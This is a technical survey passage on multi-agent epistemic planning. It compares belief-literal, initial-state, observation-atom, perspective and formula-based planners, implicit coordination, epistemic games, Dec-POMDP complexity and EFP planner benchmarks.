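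If d is fixed, the translation has polynomial size, so planning with deterministic actions is in PSPACE. It is PSPACE-complete because classical planning, the special case with d = 0, is already PSPACE-hard. If d can vary, the number of atoms grows exponentially with d.

A classical planner treats these atoms as unrelated, so nothing would stop it from reaching a state where Anne believes both p and its negation. The translation prevents this by giving each action extra effects:

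- If an action adds a belief literal, it also deletes the opposite one.
- It adds everything that follows from the new literal. If Anne believes p, for example, she also considers p possible.
- If an action deletes a literal, it also deletes every literal that would imply it.
- If it is uncertain whether an effect occurs, the action deletes the opposite of that effect. Suppose Anne tells Bob a secret that he will believe only if he trusts her. If the planning agent does not know whether he does, it can no longer assume that Bob thinks the secret is false.

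A further rule generates beliefs about what others have noticed. The person describing the task states when an agent observes an action, such as when the agent is in the room where it happens, and the translation adds the corresponding nested beliefs. Agents can also lie and hold false beliefs.

### A belief that the translation loses

Suppose a present is at the second of two post offices. Anne knows that it is at one of them but not which. The only action is to email her that the first office does not have it, and the goal is for Anne to believe that it is at the second. Let p mean that the present is at the first office and q that it is at the second. With one agent, two atoms and depth 1, there are 12 belief literals.

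| Belief literal | Before the email | After the email |
|---|---|---|
| not p | true | true |
| q | true | true |
| Anne considers p possible | true | false |
| Anne considers not p possible | true | true |
| Anne considers q possible | true | true |
| Anne considers not q possible | true | true |
| Anne believes not p | false | true |
| Anne believes q | false | false |
| p; not q; Anne believes p; Anne believes not q | false | false |

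The email adds "Anne believes not p", and the extra effects delete "Anne considers p possible". No effect adds "Anne believes q", so the classical planner reports that there is no plan. In a Kripke model, Anne starts with two possible worlds. The email deletes the one where p is true, and she then knows where the present is.

The inference fails because no belief literal expresses "Anne believes p or q". If Anne also thought that the present might have been lost in the post, she would have the same belief literals before the email, but the email would not tell her where the present is. The translation cannot distinguish these two situations.

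It can also return a wrong plan. For example, the goal might be for Anne to learn that the first office does not have the present without finding out that the second does. According to the table, the email achieves this, but Anne works out from it that the second office has the present.

A modeller can repair the example by adding an atom for "Anne believes p or q" and writing effects that use it. Muise, Belle and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, acknowledge that modellers must write such encodings carefully to preserve the logic. They exclude disjunctions because classical planners generally do not support them, and because compiling arbitrary beliefs with disjunctions could take double-exponential time.

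Disjunction also matters in beliefs whose wording has no "or". When Anne looks at the coin while Bob watches, Bob knows that she knows which side is up, meaning he knows that either she knows it is heads or she knows it is tails. This statement has depth 2, but it is not a belief literal under any depth limit.

### How the translation performs

In their 2015 experiments, Muise and colleagues gave the translated tasks to the classical planner Fast Downward. In the Corridor task, agents walk between rooms and make announcements that others in the same or a neighbouring room can hear. With three agents and depth 3, the translation had 2,590 atoms. The whole process took 38.8 seconds, of which the search took 0.01.

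The extended version uses fewer atoms because it makes no nested-belief copies of facts that every agent always knows, such as the layout of the rooms. Muise and colleagues report the following results for a Corridor task in which agents may also lie.

| Agents | Depth | Atoms | Translation time | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 54 | 0.1 s | 0.03 s |
| 7 | 1 | 70 | 0.2 s | 0.03 s |
| 3 | 3 | 558 | 0.8 s | 0.04 s |
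| 7 | 3 | 5,950 | 15.7 s | 0.7 s |
| 3 | 5 | 18,702 | 55.7 s | 3.3 s |
| 5 | 5 | 222,262 | 30 min | out of memory |
| 7 | 5 | – | out of memory | – |

All these counts equal 40 plus the formula's value for a single atom, so the last task would have needed 1,158,430 atoms.

This approach handles long plans much better than deeply nested beliefs. In a set of rescue tasks, agents search rooms for survivors and decide what to tell each other. The longest plan has 73 actions. Translation took 8.6 seconds, and the planner then found the plan in 0.6 seconds.

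The method also benefits from progress in classical planning. In the Grapevine task, agents move between rooms and share secrets with whoever is present. For one version with four agents and depth 2, switching to a newer classical planner reduced the search time from 216 to 2.4 seconds.

Muise and colleagues also compared their method with EFP 2.0, which searches over epistemic states directly, on six Grapevine tasks with four agents. Their method solved each task in under ten seconds. EFP 2.0 took between 39 seconds and 57 minutes on four of the tasks and did not solve the other two within an hour. When the irrelevant facts were removed by hand from those four tasks, EFP 2.0 took between 0.7 and 100 seconds and was much faster than their method on one of them. Irrelevant facts therefore caused part of the original gap, although their method had to handle these facts too.

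### One copy of the facts for each initial state

Kominis and Geffner (2015), in *Beliefs in Multiagent Planning*, keep disjunctive knowledge by storing what would be true in each possible initial state. Their translation uses two kinds of atom:

- L/s means that the literal L is true now if s was the actual initial state.
- Dᵢ(s, s′) means that agent i can tell s and s′ apart.

The coin under the cup has two possible initial states, h and t. At first "heads" is true for h and false for t, and neither player can tell the two apart. When Anne looks while Bob watches, the action makes D_Anne(h, t) true because "heads" has different values in the two states, and it leaves D_Bob(h, t) false.

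The translation includes an axiom that the classical planner uses to derive knowledge from these atoms. Under this axiom, agent i knows L in s if L is true for s and, for every other initial state s′, L is true for s′ or i can tell s′ from s. For nested knowledge, the translation needs one derived atom per initial state for each statement that occurs in the task, so it does not have to generate every possible belief.

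The post office example now works. There are two initial states, one for each office where the present could be. The email rules out the first state, so Anne then knows that the present is at the second office.

For a problem with p facts, a agents and N possible initial states, the translation has 2pN atoms for the facts and aN² atoms for what the agents can tell apart, before simplifications. The translation is polynomial in N because all the actions are separable, but N can be as large as 2ᵖ when all p facts are unknown.

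The main restriction is that everyone observes which action takes place, although not what each agent learns from it. Anne can look at the coin while Bob watches, but she can't look in secret. All agents must also start with the same information, and each physical action must have only one outcome. Agents therefore have knowledge but never false beliefs.

Agents can still keep some secrets. In one task, Anne is in the first of four rooms in a row, Bob is in the second and Carl is in the third. People in neighbouring rooms can hear each other. Anne has to find out a fact in Bob's room and tell Carl without Bob hearing. The plan is for Anne to learn the fact, walk to the fourth room and tell Carl from there. Fast Downward solved the translated task in 0.01 seconds.

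Kominis and Geffner also tested versions of the muddy children puzzle, in which children can see whether the others have muddy foreheads but not their own. In one version, a particular child must find out whether she is muddy by asking the others in turn whether they know their own state. With seven children, the problem has 128 initial states and about 60,000 atoms. The fastest configuration took 551 seconds, including only 1.5 seconds of search. The number of initial states is the bottleneck in this approach, as nesting depth is in that of Muise and colleagues.

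### Atoms that record who sees what

*A Simple Account of Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (Cooper, Herzig and colleagues, 2016) uses atoms of the form Sᵢp, meaning that agent i sees whether p is true. These atoms can be nested, so S_Bob S_Anne p means that Bob sees whether Anne sees whether p is true. Knowledge needs no separate atoms, because agent i knows that p is true exactly when p is true and i sees whether p is true.

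It becomes easy to express that Bob knows that Anne knows which side of the coin is up. This holds if S_Anne heads and S_Bob S_Anne heads are both true. *A Lightweight Epistemic Logic and its Application to Planning*, a 2021 extension of this approach, presents the ability to express such statements as its main advantage over belief literals. It also adds an operator for a group's common knowledge of whether something is true.

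But this method also cannot properly represent "Anne knows p or q", for a different reason. An agent who sees p knows its value, and one who does not see p knows nothing about it. In this logic, knowing "p or q" is therefore equivalent to knowing p or knowing q, so Anne cannot know that the present is at one of the two post offices without knowing which.

With p propositions and a agents, there are at most p · (1 + a + a(a − 1) + … + a(a − 1)ᵈ⁻¹) atoms up to depth d, excluding redundant repetitions. For one coin and two agents, the limit is 5 atoms at depth 2, compared with 42 belief literals. The translation into a classical task is polynomial, and the plan existence problem is PSPACE-complete. However, the task description must list the effects on every nested atom it uses, so it can still become large when the goal is deeply nested.

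Cooper and colleagues used their translation to find a plan for a student who wants to read an exam in her teacher's office without the teacher knowing. If the teacher always closes the door when leaving, there is no plan. If the teacher may leave it open, the planner finds a four-action plan in which the teacher opens the door and the student enters, reads the exam and leaves.

Cooper and colleagues had to forbid the teacher from leaving after she sees the student read the exam. Otherwise, she would forget that she had caught the student, because when she leaves she stops seeing whether the student knows the exam. They acknowledge that the restriction to knowledge makes such actions counter-intuitive. A 2024 version of the approach also handles false beliefs, but it defines actions only for beliefs up to depth 2. It cannot express, for example, that Anne knows Bob is not observing the coin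 but does not know what he believes about it.

They also tested the gossip problem, in which friends exchange all they know in telephone calls until everyone knows every secret. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Epistemic Planning* (Herzig, 2020) compares its role in epistemic planning to that of the blocks world in classical planning. Five friends need six calls. If everyone must also know that everyone knows every secret, they need nine, and Cooper and colleagues' experiments confirmed that no shorter plan exists.

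### Computing beliefs only when needed

In *What you get is what you see* (2019), Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky argue that translating all beliefs in advance takes a lot of computation even if the search that follows is fast. Their planner stores only the facts. It uses Functional STRIPS, an extension of STRIPS in which conditions can call functions. One function calculates what an agent can see in a given state, and the planner calls it to evaluate any precondition or goal that involves knowledge.

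Their justified perspective model of 2023 extends this to belief. An agent believes that a variable still has the value she last saw. Suppose Anne sees that a coin shows heads and leaves the room, and Bob then turns the coin over. Her perspective is the sequence of states she believes occurred, and it ends with the coin still showing heads. To find out what Carl thinks Anne believes, the planner computes Carl's perspective from the actual sequence and then Anne's perspective from Carl's.

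A belief of depth d takes d such computations, so the method needs no atoms for beliefs and has no fixed depth limit. But beliefs depend on the whole sequence of states. Two sequences can end with the same facts but differ in what Anne last saw, so a planner cannot discard one just because the facts match.

A perspective gives each variable one value or marks it as unknown. If Anne has seen neither post office, both p and q are unknown, so this method also cannot store her belief that one of them is true.

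Two papers from December 2024 extend the model. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* adds group beliefs, including common belief. *Beyond Static Assumptions* addresses the assumption that variables do not change while nobody is watching, which is reasonable for a coin under a cup but not for a moving train. Its model lets agents predict such changes.

The table shows how many atoms each method needs if it stores every possibility. In both cases, every combination of facts is possible initially.

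| Method | 2 agents, 2 facts, depth 2 | 5 agents, 10 facts, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Muise and colleagues | 84 | 22,220 |
| Kominis and Geffner, without derived atoms | 48 | 5,263,360 |
| Cooper and colleagues | 10 | 1,060 |
| Perspectives | 2 | 10 |

The order can change if the agents start with more information. With only ten possible initial states in the second case, Kominis and Geffner's translation needs 700 atoms instead of more than five million.

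### Keeping beliefs as formulas

In *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2018) present MEPK, a planner that represents a state by a formula, possibly containing disjunctions, about the agents' beliefs. MEPK uses neither Kripke models nor classical planning. Wan, Fang and Liu published an extended version of this work in 2021.

MEPK rewrites every formula into a normal form that lists, for each agent, the possibilities she considers. In the post office example, Anne's list has two entries, "p and not q" and "q and not p", meaning that she considers each possible and is sure that one of them is true. When she learns that p is false, the planner revises the formula and only the second entry remains, so she believes q.

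The rewritten formula can be exponentially longer than the original. Checking whether one such formula implies another is also intractable, so MEPK uses a stricter test that takes polynomial time. MEPK's plans can branch on what an agent observes, and agents can have false beliefs.

Muise and colleagues tried to compare MEPK with their translation on the smallest Grapevine task. Their own description of the task has fewer than 100 lines, but to reproduce its effects in MEPK's language they had to write out the extra rules, which took more than 12,000 lines. The translation solved the task in under a second, while MEPK ran out of memory. They stress that the comparison was not fair, because MEPK had to process a task designed for a classical planner. The experiment shows how hard it is to move tasks between the two systems, but gives little evidence about which is better at tasks with disjunctive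 beliefs.

### Do practical tasks fit the restrictions?

Muise and colleagues argue that planners need restricted representations to solve large tasks and not just epistemic puzzles. They report, from their own experience rather than a survey of applications, that most of the interesting uses they have found need only depth 1 or 2. The translation is small at these depths. With five agents, it needs 222 atoms per fact at depth 2, compared with 222,222 at depth 5.

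The family's birthday surprise fits these limits. Bolander and colleagues state its goal as having the parcel, with the husband knowing this and the daughter not. Each part is a fact or a belief literal of depth 1. They also note that many relevant tasks belong to classes much easier than epistemic planning in general.

One argument for Kripke models is that they can represent beliefs about beliefs to any depth. In the coordinated attack problem, a Kripke model needs 12 worlds after ten messages. To represent the same shared knowledge, the method of Muise and colleagues needs depth 10, which means about 2.8 million belief literals for each fact, or 8,186 if it excludes agents' beliefs about their own beliefs. Kominis and Geffner's method cannot represent the problem because the sender does not observe whether the message arrives.

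Huang and colleagues criticise translations for producing only plans without branches, allowing only public actions and excluding disjunctive beliefs, but not every method has these limitations. Muise and colleagues' method allows private actions, and an extended version can produce branching plans. Kominis and Geffner's method handles disjunctive knowledge.

In *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, Fabiano (2021) raises a different objection, that some planners require the modeller to specify how each action changes beliefs. People can easily forget or misdescribe a nested belief, and Fabiano thinks the planner should work out these changes itself. The rule for what agents notice partly answers this objection because it generates nested beliefs automatically, but it does not help with conclusions that depend on a disjunction, such as Anne's in the post office example.

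The strongest argument against belief literals is therefore about disjunction more than depth. Bob's knowledge that Anne knows which side is up has depth 2, well within the range that Muise and colleagues consider typical, and people rely on such knowledge whenever they decide whom to ask. Cooper and colleagues' translation can express this knowledge but cannot represent reasoning by elimination. Kominis and Geffner's translation can represent both, as long as nobody acts in secret. None of these translations is enough, without extra hand-written rules, for the father who wants to fetch the present unnoticed and also prevent his daughter from working out where it is.

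## When the agents choose their own actions

All the complexity results so far assume one planner who fixes the whole sequence of actions. If each agent chooses its own actions using only what it knows, a sequence that leads to the goal may fail because the agent due to act next may have no reason to do so.

### Plans that every agent can continue

Engesser, Bolander and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination*, consider agents who share a goal but cannot agree on a plan in advance. Every action has an owner, the agent who carries it out, and any communication must itself be an action in the plan. Let ((α))φ mean that α is applicable and that φ is true afterwards. A sequence α₁, …, αₙ is an ordinary plan for the goal γ if the initial state satisfies

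((α₁)) ((α₂)) … ((αₙ)) γ.

If i owns the first action, j the second and k the last, the sequence is an implicitly coordinated plan if the initial state satisfies the stronger formula

Kᵢ((α₁)) Kⱼ((α₂)) … Kₖ((αₙ)) γ.

The agent who owns the first action must know that it is applicable and that, after it is performed, the owner of the second action will know the same about the second action and the rest of the plan. This requirement repeats for each later action, and the owner of the last action must know that it will achieve the goal.

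Suppose Anne is away and has left her key under the doormat for Bob, who doesn't know where it is. The goal is for Bob to have the key, and the only action is for Bob to look under the mat and take the key if it is there. There are two worlds, one with the key under the mat and one without. Anne can tell them apart, but Bob can't. The one-step plan "Bob looks under the mat" is a valid central plan, because the key really is there. But it fails the new test, because in one of the worlds Bob considers possible, he looks and finds nothing. Anne can foresee this, so she cannot count on him to look.

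If Anne can also phone Bob and tell him where the key is, the plan "Anne phones, Bob looks" passes. Her announcement deletes the world without the key, so Bob then knows that looking will succeed. Anne knows in advance that he will know this, so she doesn't have to tell him what to do.

A program can check a plan by following it step by step and, before each action, designating all the worlds that the action's owner considers possible. Engesser and colleagues call this a perspective shift. The result can depend on who is planning. Suppose Anne has a letter for Carl but can only hand it to Bob, who can pass it on. Bob and Carl know that the letter is for one of them but not which. Anne can verify the plan "Anne gives it to Bob, Bob gives it to Carl", because she knows that Bob will read the name on the envelope. Bob cannot verify it beforehand, since the letter might be for him. But he can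 find a branching plan in which he keeps the letter if it has his name on it and otherwise passes it on.

Finding implicitly coordinated plans is undecidable in general. We can take any task for two S5 agents and add a third agent who can tell all worlds and events apart and owns every action. This agent always knows whether a plan works, so the implicitly coordinated plans are exactly the ordinary ones. Propositional conditions may not help as much as they do for a central planner. The decidability proof for T(0, 0) relies on a goal of fixed depth, but the formula for implicit coordination has one knowledge operator per action, so it gets deeper as the plan gets longer.

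### Robots with private destinations

In *Implicitly Coordinated Multi-Agent Path Finding under Destination Uncertainty*, Nebel, Bolander and colleagues (2019) studied a much simpler problem, for which they could prove exact results. Robots stand on the nodes of a graph and move one at a time to an empty neighbouring node until each has reached its destination. They cannot communicate about their plans. Each robot plans moves for all the robots, and whichever acts first carries out its move. Any robot whose plan doesn't fit that move then makes a new plan.

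Even if all destinations are common knowledge, agents that plan separately can fail to coordinate. Suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a corridor, with a side bay, node 4, next to node 2. Robot S has to go from 1 to 3, and robot C from 3 to 2. They need five moves if C goes into the bay first, and seven if S does. They deadlock if each chooses the plan in which the other moves first.

Nebel and colleagues avoid deadlocks by requiring robots to be eager, meaning they never wait for another robot if they could make the next move themselves. Eager robots can still undo each other's moves forever. One remedy is to allow only shortest plans. In the corridor, both robots then agree that C moves first. Another remedy is to make robots conservative, meaning any new plan must start from the original positions and include all the moves already made. Since no plan may visit the same situation twice, conservative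 robots cannot keep undoing each other's moves.

The results change if each robot knows only its own destination and a set of possible destinations for every other robot. In this setting, a robot may announce that it has arrived and must then stay where it is.

| Type of eager robot | Destinations are common knowledge | Destinations are private |
|---|---|---|
| No further requirement | may never finish | may never finish |
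| Shortest plans only | succeeds in the fewest possible moves | may never finish |
| Conservative | succeeds, perhaps after exponentially many moves | succeeds, perhaps after exponentially many moves |
| Conservative, shortest plans only | succeeds after polynomially many moves | succeeds after polynomially many moves |

These guarantees hold only if the problem has a solution. The exponential case can arise even when every robot is one step from its destination. With 21 robots, for example, the robots may step back and forth through every combination of positions, making about two million moves instead of 21.

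With private destinations, shortest plans are no longer enough because the robots disagree about how long a plan is. A robot counts the steps to its own destination, while the others have to allow for the furthest destination it might have. Nebel and colleagues construct an example in which two robots return to their starting positions after four moves, each of which was the first step of a shortest plan for the robot that made it. Conservative robots avoid this because, once a robot has to explain another's earlier moves, it plans from the other robot's point of view and ignores its own private destination, so their estimates agree.

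A plan must now work for every combination of possible destinations. Suppose the nodes are the corners of a square, numbered 1 to 4 in order. S is in corner 1 and has to reach 2 or 3, and C is in corner 2 and has to reach 1 or 4. S can move to 4 and C to 1. In the resulting situation, S can reach either of its possible destinations without C having to move, and after S has announced its arrival, C can reach either of its own. Nebel and colleagues call this kind of situation a stepping stone. They prove that every solvable problem has a plan that branches only at stepping stones, and that on a graph with n nodes the plan's longest branch has at most on the order of n⁴ actions.

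When destinations are common knowledge, deciding whether any plan exists takes polynomial time, and deciding whether one exists with at most k moves is NP-complete. When destinations are private, deciding whether a plan exists with at most k actions is PSPACE-complete. The hardness proof translates quantified Boolean formulas into planning problems for robots. A robot with two possible destinations represents a universally quantified variable, because the plan must work for both destinations. A robot that can choose between two temporary parking places represents an existentially quantified variable. Each of the other robots represents a clause and can avoid a detour only if a parked robot has left open a path for one of that clause's literals.

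For a fixed number of robots c, the problem can be solved in time on the order of n^(c² + c), which is n⁶ for two robots. It is much easier than general epistemic planning because every robot sees every move. The robots' shared uncertainty is a list of possible destinations that can only shrink.

The robots also ignore some evidence about each other's destinations. Suppose S knows that C may be heading for the end of a corridor. If C could go straight there but enters a side bay instead, S could conclude that C is heading somewhere else. Game theorists call such reasoning forward induction. Nebel's *Some Thoughts on Forward Induction in Multi-Agent-Path Finding Under Destination Uncertainty* describes its absence as a shortcoming of implicit coordination, and Bolander still listed it as an open problem in 2023.

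### Games against an adversary

*Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, 2019) added opponents who may try to prevent the goal. In the paper's first game, a controller and an environment take turns choosing events. Both know the complete state, and the agents only watch and update their knowledge. The controller needs a strategy that reaches the goal whatever the environment does. A strategy is a rule that selects the controller's next event after every possible course of play.

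In the coordinated attack problem, for example, one message is enough for general b to learn that general a will attack, provided it arrives. If the environment decides whether the enemy captures the messenger, the controller has no winning strategy.

In the second game, the agents themselves are the players, divided into two opposing teams. An agent must choose the same action in any two situations she cannot tell apart. A strategy that meets this condition is called uniform, and a distributed strategy consists of one uniform strategy for each member of a team. The table gives the complexity of deciding whether a solution exists.

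| What the task asks for | Public announcements | Public actions | Propositional actions | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | decidable | undecidable |
| Controller strategy | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | decidable | undecidable |
| Distributed strategy | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |

Public announcements only delete worlds, so a winning controller never needs more than about two moves per initial world. A similar limit on plan length puts planning in NP. With an opponent, the task becomes a game that an alternating machine can play out in polynomial time. Such machines solve exactly the PSPACE problems in that time, so the task is in PSPACE. In the hardness proof, the announcements set the variables of a propositional formula, as in the NP-hardness proof for planning, but the environment now sets every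 second variable.

Public actions can also change facts, so a game may last exponentially long, although each state fits into polynomial memory. Adding an opponent therefore raises the complexity from PSPACE to EXPTIME, as uncertain outcomes do for a single planner who sees the full state. That planning problem is the special case of the game with a single world, where the environment chooses the outcomes.

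Propositional actions can make the epistemic state grow without limit, but the controller's game still has a finite description. A position consists of the last event, the current facts and whose turn it is. With m atoms, |W| initial worlds and |E| events, there are at most |W| + |E| · 2^(m+1) positions, or 10,242 for ten atoms, two worlds and five events. Maubert and colleagues combine this description with an existing algorithm for games with epistemic goals. For a goal of depth k, the algorithm takes time k-fold exponential in the number of positions. Since that number is exponential in m, the controller's problem is in (k + 1)-EXPTIME, the same upper bound originally proved for planning.

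For distributed strategies, the problem is undecidable even with propositional actions and only two players against one. The proof uses a game played on a finite automaton. In each round, the opponent enters two bits. Anne learns only the first and enters a bit of her own, then Bob learns only the second and enters his. Anne and Bob win if the automaton reaches one of their winning states before one of the opponent's. Although the automaton is finite, the opponent can use it to check their answers against each other. Because Anne and Bob cannot communicate, this can force them to give consistent answers about a computation of any length. This difficulty does not arise in the controller's game, where a single player sees everything.

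The problem becomes decidable again if information is hierarchical, meaning that the team members can be ranked so that each knows at least as much as the next. This would be true if Anne learned everything that Bob learns.

When all announcements and actions are public, finding distributed strategies is no harder than finding a strategy for the controller. Every agent sees every action, so the agents differ only in what they know about the starting position, and no action adds possible worlds.

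Uniformity is a weaker requirement than implicit coordination. Looking under the mat is a uniform strategy for Bob, because he does the same thing whether or not the key is there. It also succeeds from the actual world, although he doesn't know that it will. For public actions, Maubert and colleagues' algorithm also checks that, after each choice by a team member, the strategy succeeds from every world she considers possible, which amounts to a perspective shift.

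### Decentralised decision processes

Researchers who study teams of robots often use a different model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It has a finite set of states, and at every step each agent receives its own observation and chooses an action. The combination of actions determines the probabilities of the next state and observations, and the team's shared reward. A local policy tells an agent what to do after each possible sequence of its own observations. The decision problem is whether some combination of local policies achieves at least a given expected reward within a given number of steps, called the horizon.

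Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents if the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems that a nondeterministic algorithm can solve in exponential time. It contains EXPTIME, so the problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. With the same limit on the horizon, the single-agent problem is PSPACE-complete, or P-complete if the agent can see the state. These results are for inputs that list every state, so unlike in classical planning, the difficulty does not come from a compact description.

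Local policies can be very large. With two possible observations and a horizon of 20, each agent needs an action for 1,048,575 observation sequences. An algorithm for one agent can examine these sequences and choose actions one at a time, without storing the policy. With two agents, Anne must act the same way whatever Bob has observed, so her choice in one branch of the search restricts what she may do in others. An algorithm can still guess all the local policies and check them in exponential time, which puts the problem in NEXP.

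The hardness proof uses this separation between the agents. It starts from the problem of covering an n × n board with tiles so that neighbouring tiles fit together, which is NEXP-complete when n is written in binary. Each agent is given one random square and must name the tile that belongs there. The team loses reward if the agents name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that do not fit together for neighbouring squares. Neither agent knows which square the other was given, so they are sure to avoid a penalty only if their policies follow a single correct tiling of the whole board. For n = 1,024, a square's coordinates take only 20 bits, but the policies must cover more than a million squares.

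If the horizon is infinite, the problem is undecidable even for one agent. By contrast, the undecidability of distributed strategies requires at least two players on the same team.

A Dec-POMDP doesn't need formulas such as "Anne knows that Bob does not know", because a planner chooses all the agents' policies together before anyone acts. Given Bob's policy and her own observations, Anne could calculate how likely he is to have seen each sequence of observations, what he would do in each case, what he would infer about her, and so on. She doesn't have to, because the policies already take all this into account. Bob can likewise follow the instruction to look under the mat without knowing why.

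Beliefs about beliefs are therefore implicit in the probabilities and policies. This works well when only the outcome matters. But the reward depends on states and actions, so it can't directly express a goal such as keeping the daughter from knowing about her present. *Collective Counterfactual Planning* (2026) contrasts limits on knowledge in epistemic planning with limits on observation in Dec-POMDPs.

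Nebel and colleagues object that their robots cannot compute the policies centrally. Interactive POMDPs do not require this, because each agent plans for itself, but Nebel and colleagues found it unclear how to use them for path finding with private destinations.

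## Planners that search over Kripke models and how far they get

A planner that places no restrictions on beliefs has to search over Kripke models directly. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, give two reasons why such planners are slow. Applying actions to epistemic states and evaluating formulas in them take far more computation than in classical planning. The planners also have few effective heuristics, so they search blindly, and the number of action sequences grows rapidly with plan length. Work on EFP, a planner that first appeared in 2018, has considerably reduced the first problem but made less progress on the second.

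### Describing actions by who is watching

EFP reads tasks written in mA*, an action language by Baral, Gelfond, Pontelli and Son. This saves the modeller the work of writing a separate event model for every action. Each mA* action either changes facts, lets an agent sense a fact, or makes an announcement. For each action, the modeller states which agents are fully observant, partially observant or oblivious, which can depend on the situation, such as whether Bob is looking. The planner then builds the event model from a template.

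*Planning while Believing to Know*, Fabiano's doctoral thesis on EFP, gives these templates. The sensing template has three events: the fact turns out to be true, it turns out to be false, or nothing happens. Fully observant agents can distinguish all three. Partially observant agents cannot tell the first two apart, and oblivious agents are sure that nothing is happening. When Anne looks at the coin while Bob watches, she is fully observant and he is partially observant. When she looks in secret, he is oblivious. The product update computes the resulting beliefs about beliefs, so the modeller does not have to list them.

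The planner also needs a Kripke model to start from, but a description such as "Anne does not know which side is up" is true in infinitely many. EFP accepts only a restricted form of description, which leaves finitely many S5 starting states. Agents therefore start without false beliefs, although secret actions can mislead them later. If the description does not mention a fact, EFP 2.0 (2020) assumes it is common knowledge that nobody knows whether the fact is true.

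### Storing and comparing epistemic states

The 2018 version of EFP stored every state as an ordinary Kripke model. It did not contract these models or check whether it had already visited a state. Fabiano measured the consequences on Coin in the Box, a task in which three agents are in a room with a locked box containing a coin, and one agent has the key. After five actions, the stored model had 85 worlds, although 23 would have been enough. After ten, it had 1,461 instead of 59.

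EFP 2.0 added contraction, a check for repeated states, and another way of storing states. It can use "possibilities" instead of Kripke models. A possibility specifies which facts are true and, for each agent, the set of possibilities that the agent considers open. This set may include the possibility itself, so the definition is circular, but a program can store it as a small system of equations. For the coin under the cup, there are two:

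- h = heads is true; Anne considers h and t possible; Bob considers h and t possible.
- t = heads is false; Anne considers h and t possible; Bob considers h and t possible.

If Anne now looks in secret, the new state needs only one more equation:

- h′ = heads is true; Anne considers only h′ possible; Bob considers h and t possible.

Bob's view has not changed, so the planner can refer to the old equations instead of copying them.

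Fabiano tested the changes separately on a version of the secret-sharing task Grapevine with 4 agents, 12 facts and 40 actions. The table shows the run times for goals that need four, five and six actions, with a limit of 25 minutes.

| How states are stored | Skips repeated states? | 4 actions | 5 actions | 6 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke models, not contracted | no | 403 s | timed out | timed out |
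| Kripke models, not contracted | yes | 275 s | timed out | timed out |
| Kripke models, contracted | no | 179 s | timed out | timed out |
| Kripke models, contracted | yes | 111 s | 776 s | timed out |
| Possibilities | no | 13 s | 124 s | 428 s |
| Possibilities | yes | 7 s | 37 s | 109 s |

For the four-action goal, contraction makes the planner a little over twice as fast, and using possibilities makes it more than ten times faster still. Skipping repeated states saves less than half the time on the shortest plan but about three quarters on the longest, because longer searches reach the same states more often.

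Contraction can slow a planner down. In Collaboration and Communication, agents walk along a corridor, look for boxes and tell each other what they have found. On one of these tasks, the planner took 592 seconds with contraction and 438 without it. Comparing states also takes time, since the planner has to check whether two models are bisimilar. Bolander and colleagues describe a method from a 2021 planner that orders the worlds during contraction, so that bisimilar states become identical models and the planner needs no separate check.

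Some of EFP 2.0's run time and memory use had nothing to do with epistemic logic. Fabiano profiled the planner and found that much of both went to text strings it used as internal names. Replacing them with bit patterns roughly halved the run time on Grapevine tasks with four agents. On one of those tasks, memory use fell from 6.2 gigabytes to less than 1.

### How large the solved tasks are

The 2018 planner and EFP 2.0 with possibilities performed as follows on the same machine, again with a limit of 25 minutes.

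| Task | Agents | Facts | Actions | Plan length | EFP, 2018 | EFP 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration and Communication | 2 | 10 | 16 | 7 | 49 s | 2.6 s |
| Collaboration and Communication | 2 | 14 | 28 | 7 | timed out | 39 s |
| Collaboration and Communication | 3 | 14 | 42 | 6 | 473 s | 25 s |
| Collaboration and Communication | 3 | 14 | 42 | 7 | timed out | 175 s |
| Coin in the Box | 3 | 8 | 21 | 7 | wrong plan | 7 s |
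| Grapevine | 4 | 12 | 40 | 6 | wrong plan | 109 s |

The wrong plans came from programming errors in the 2018 version, which EFP 2.0 corrected.

EFP 2.0 is much faster, but its run time still grows exponentially with plan length. In the Collaboration and Communication task with three agents and 42 actions, EFP 2.0 took 0.15 seconds to find a three-action plan and 175 seconds to find a seven-action plan, so each extra action multiplied the time by almost six on average. At that rate, a twelve-action plan would take about two weeks.

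Having many agents does not by itself make a task slow to solve. Selective Communication resembles the Corridor task, with announcements that carry only to nearby rooms. With 9 agents, 12 facts and only 14 actions, the version without the text strings found an eleven-action plan in 4.5 seconds. Memory is a tighter limit than time on this task. The search used 3.2 gigabytes, about three times as much as for a ten-action plan, and at this rate a thirteen-action plan would exceed the test machine's 32 gigabytes.

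Deeply nested belief conditions can make even a tiny task slow to solve. In Assembly Line, two agents each process one part of a product and decide whether to assemble it or start again. The task has 4 facts and 6 actions, and its versions differ only in the depth of the beliefs that the actions require.

| Depth of the required beliefs | Run time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 s |
| 6 | 1.5 s |
| 7 | 16 s |
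| 8 | 91 s |
| 9 | 1,003 s |
| common belief | 0.06 s |

The slowdown on Assembly Line comes from checking formulas rather than from the search. In the tests by Briglia and colleagues, breadth-first search expanded only 14 states at every depth it could handle, and the plan had five actions. *Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP* (2020) explains that EFP 2.0 evaluates a formula of depth d by following every path of d arrows through the model, and the number of such paths can grow exponentially with d. A better algorithm could avoid this growth by evaluating each part of the formula only once in each world, which takes polynomial time. The slowdown is therefore a weakness of the program and does not show that deep beliefs are inherently slow to check.

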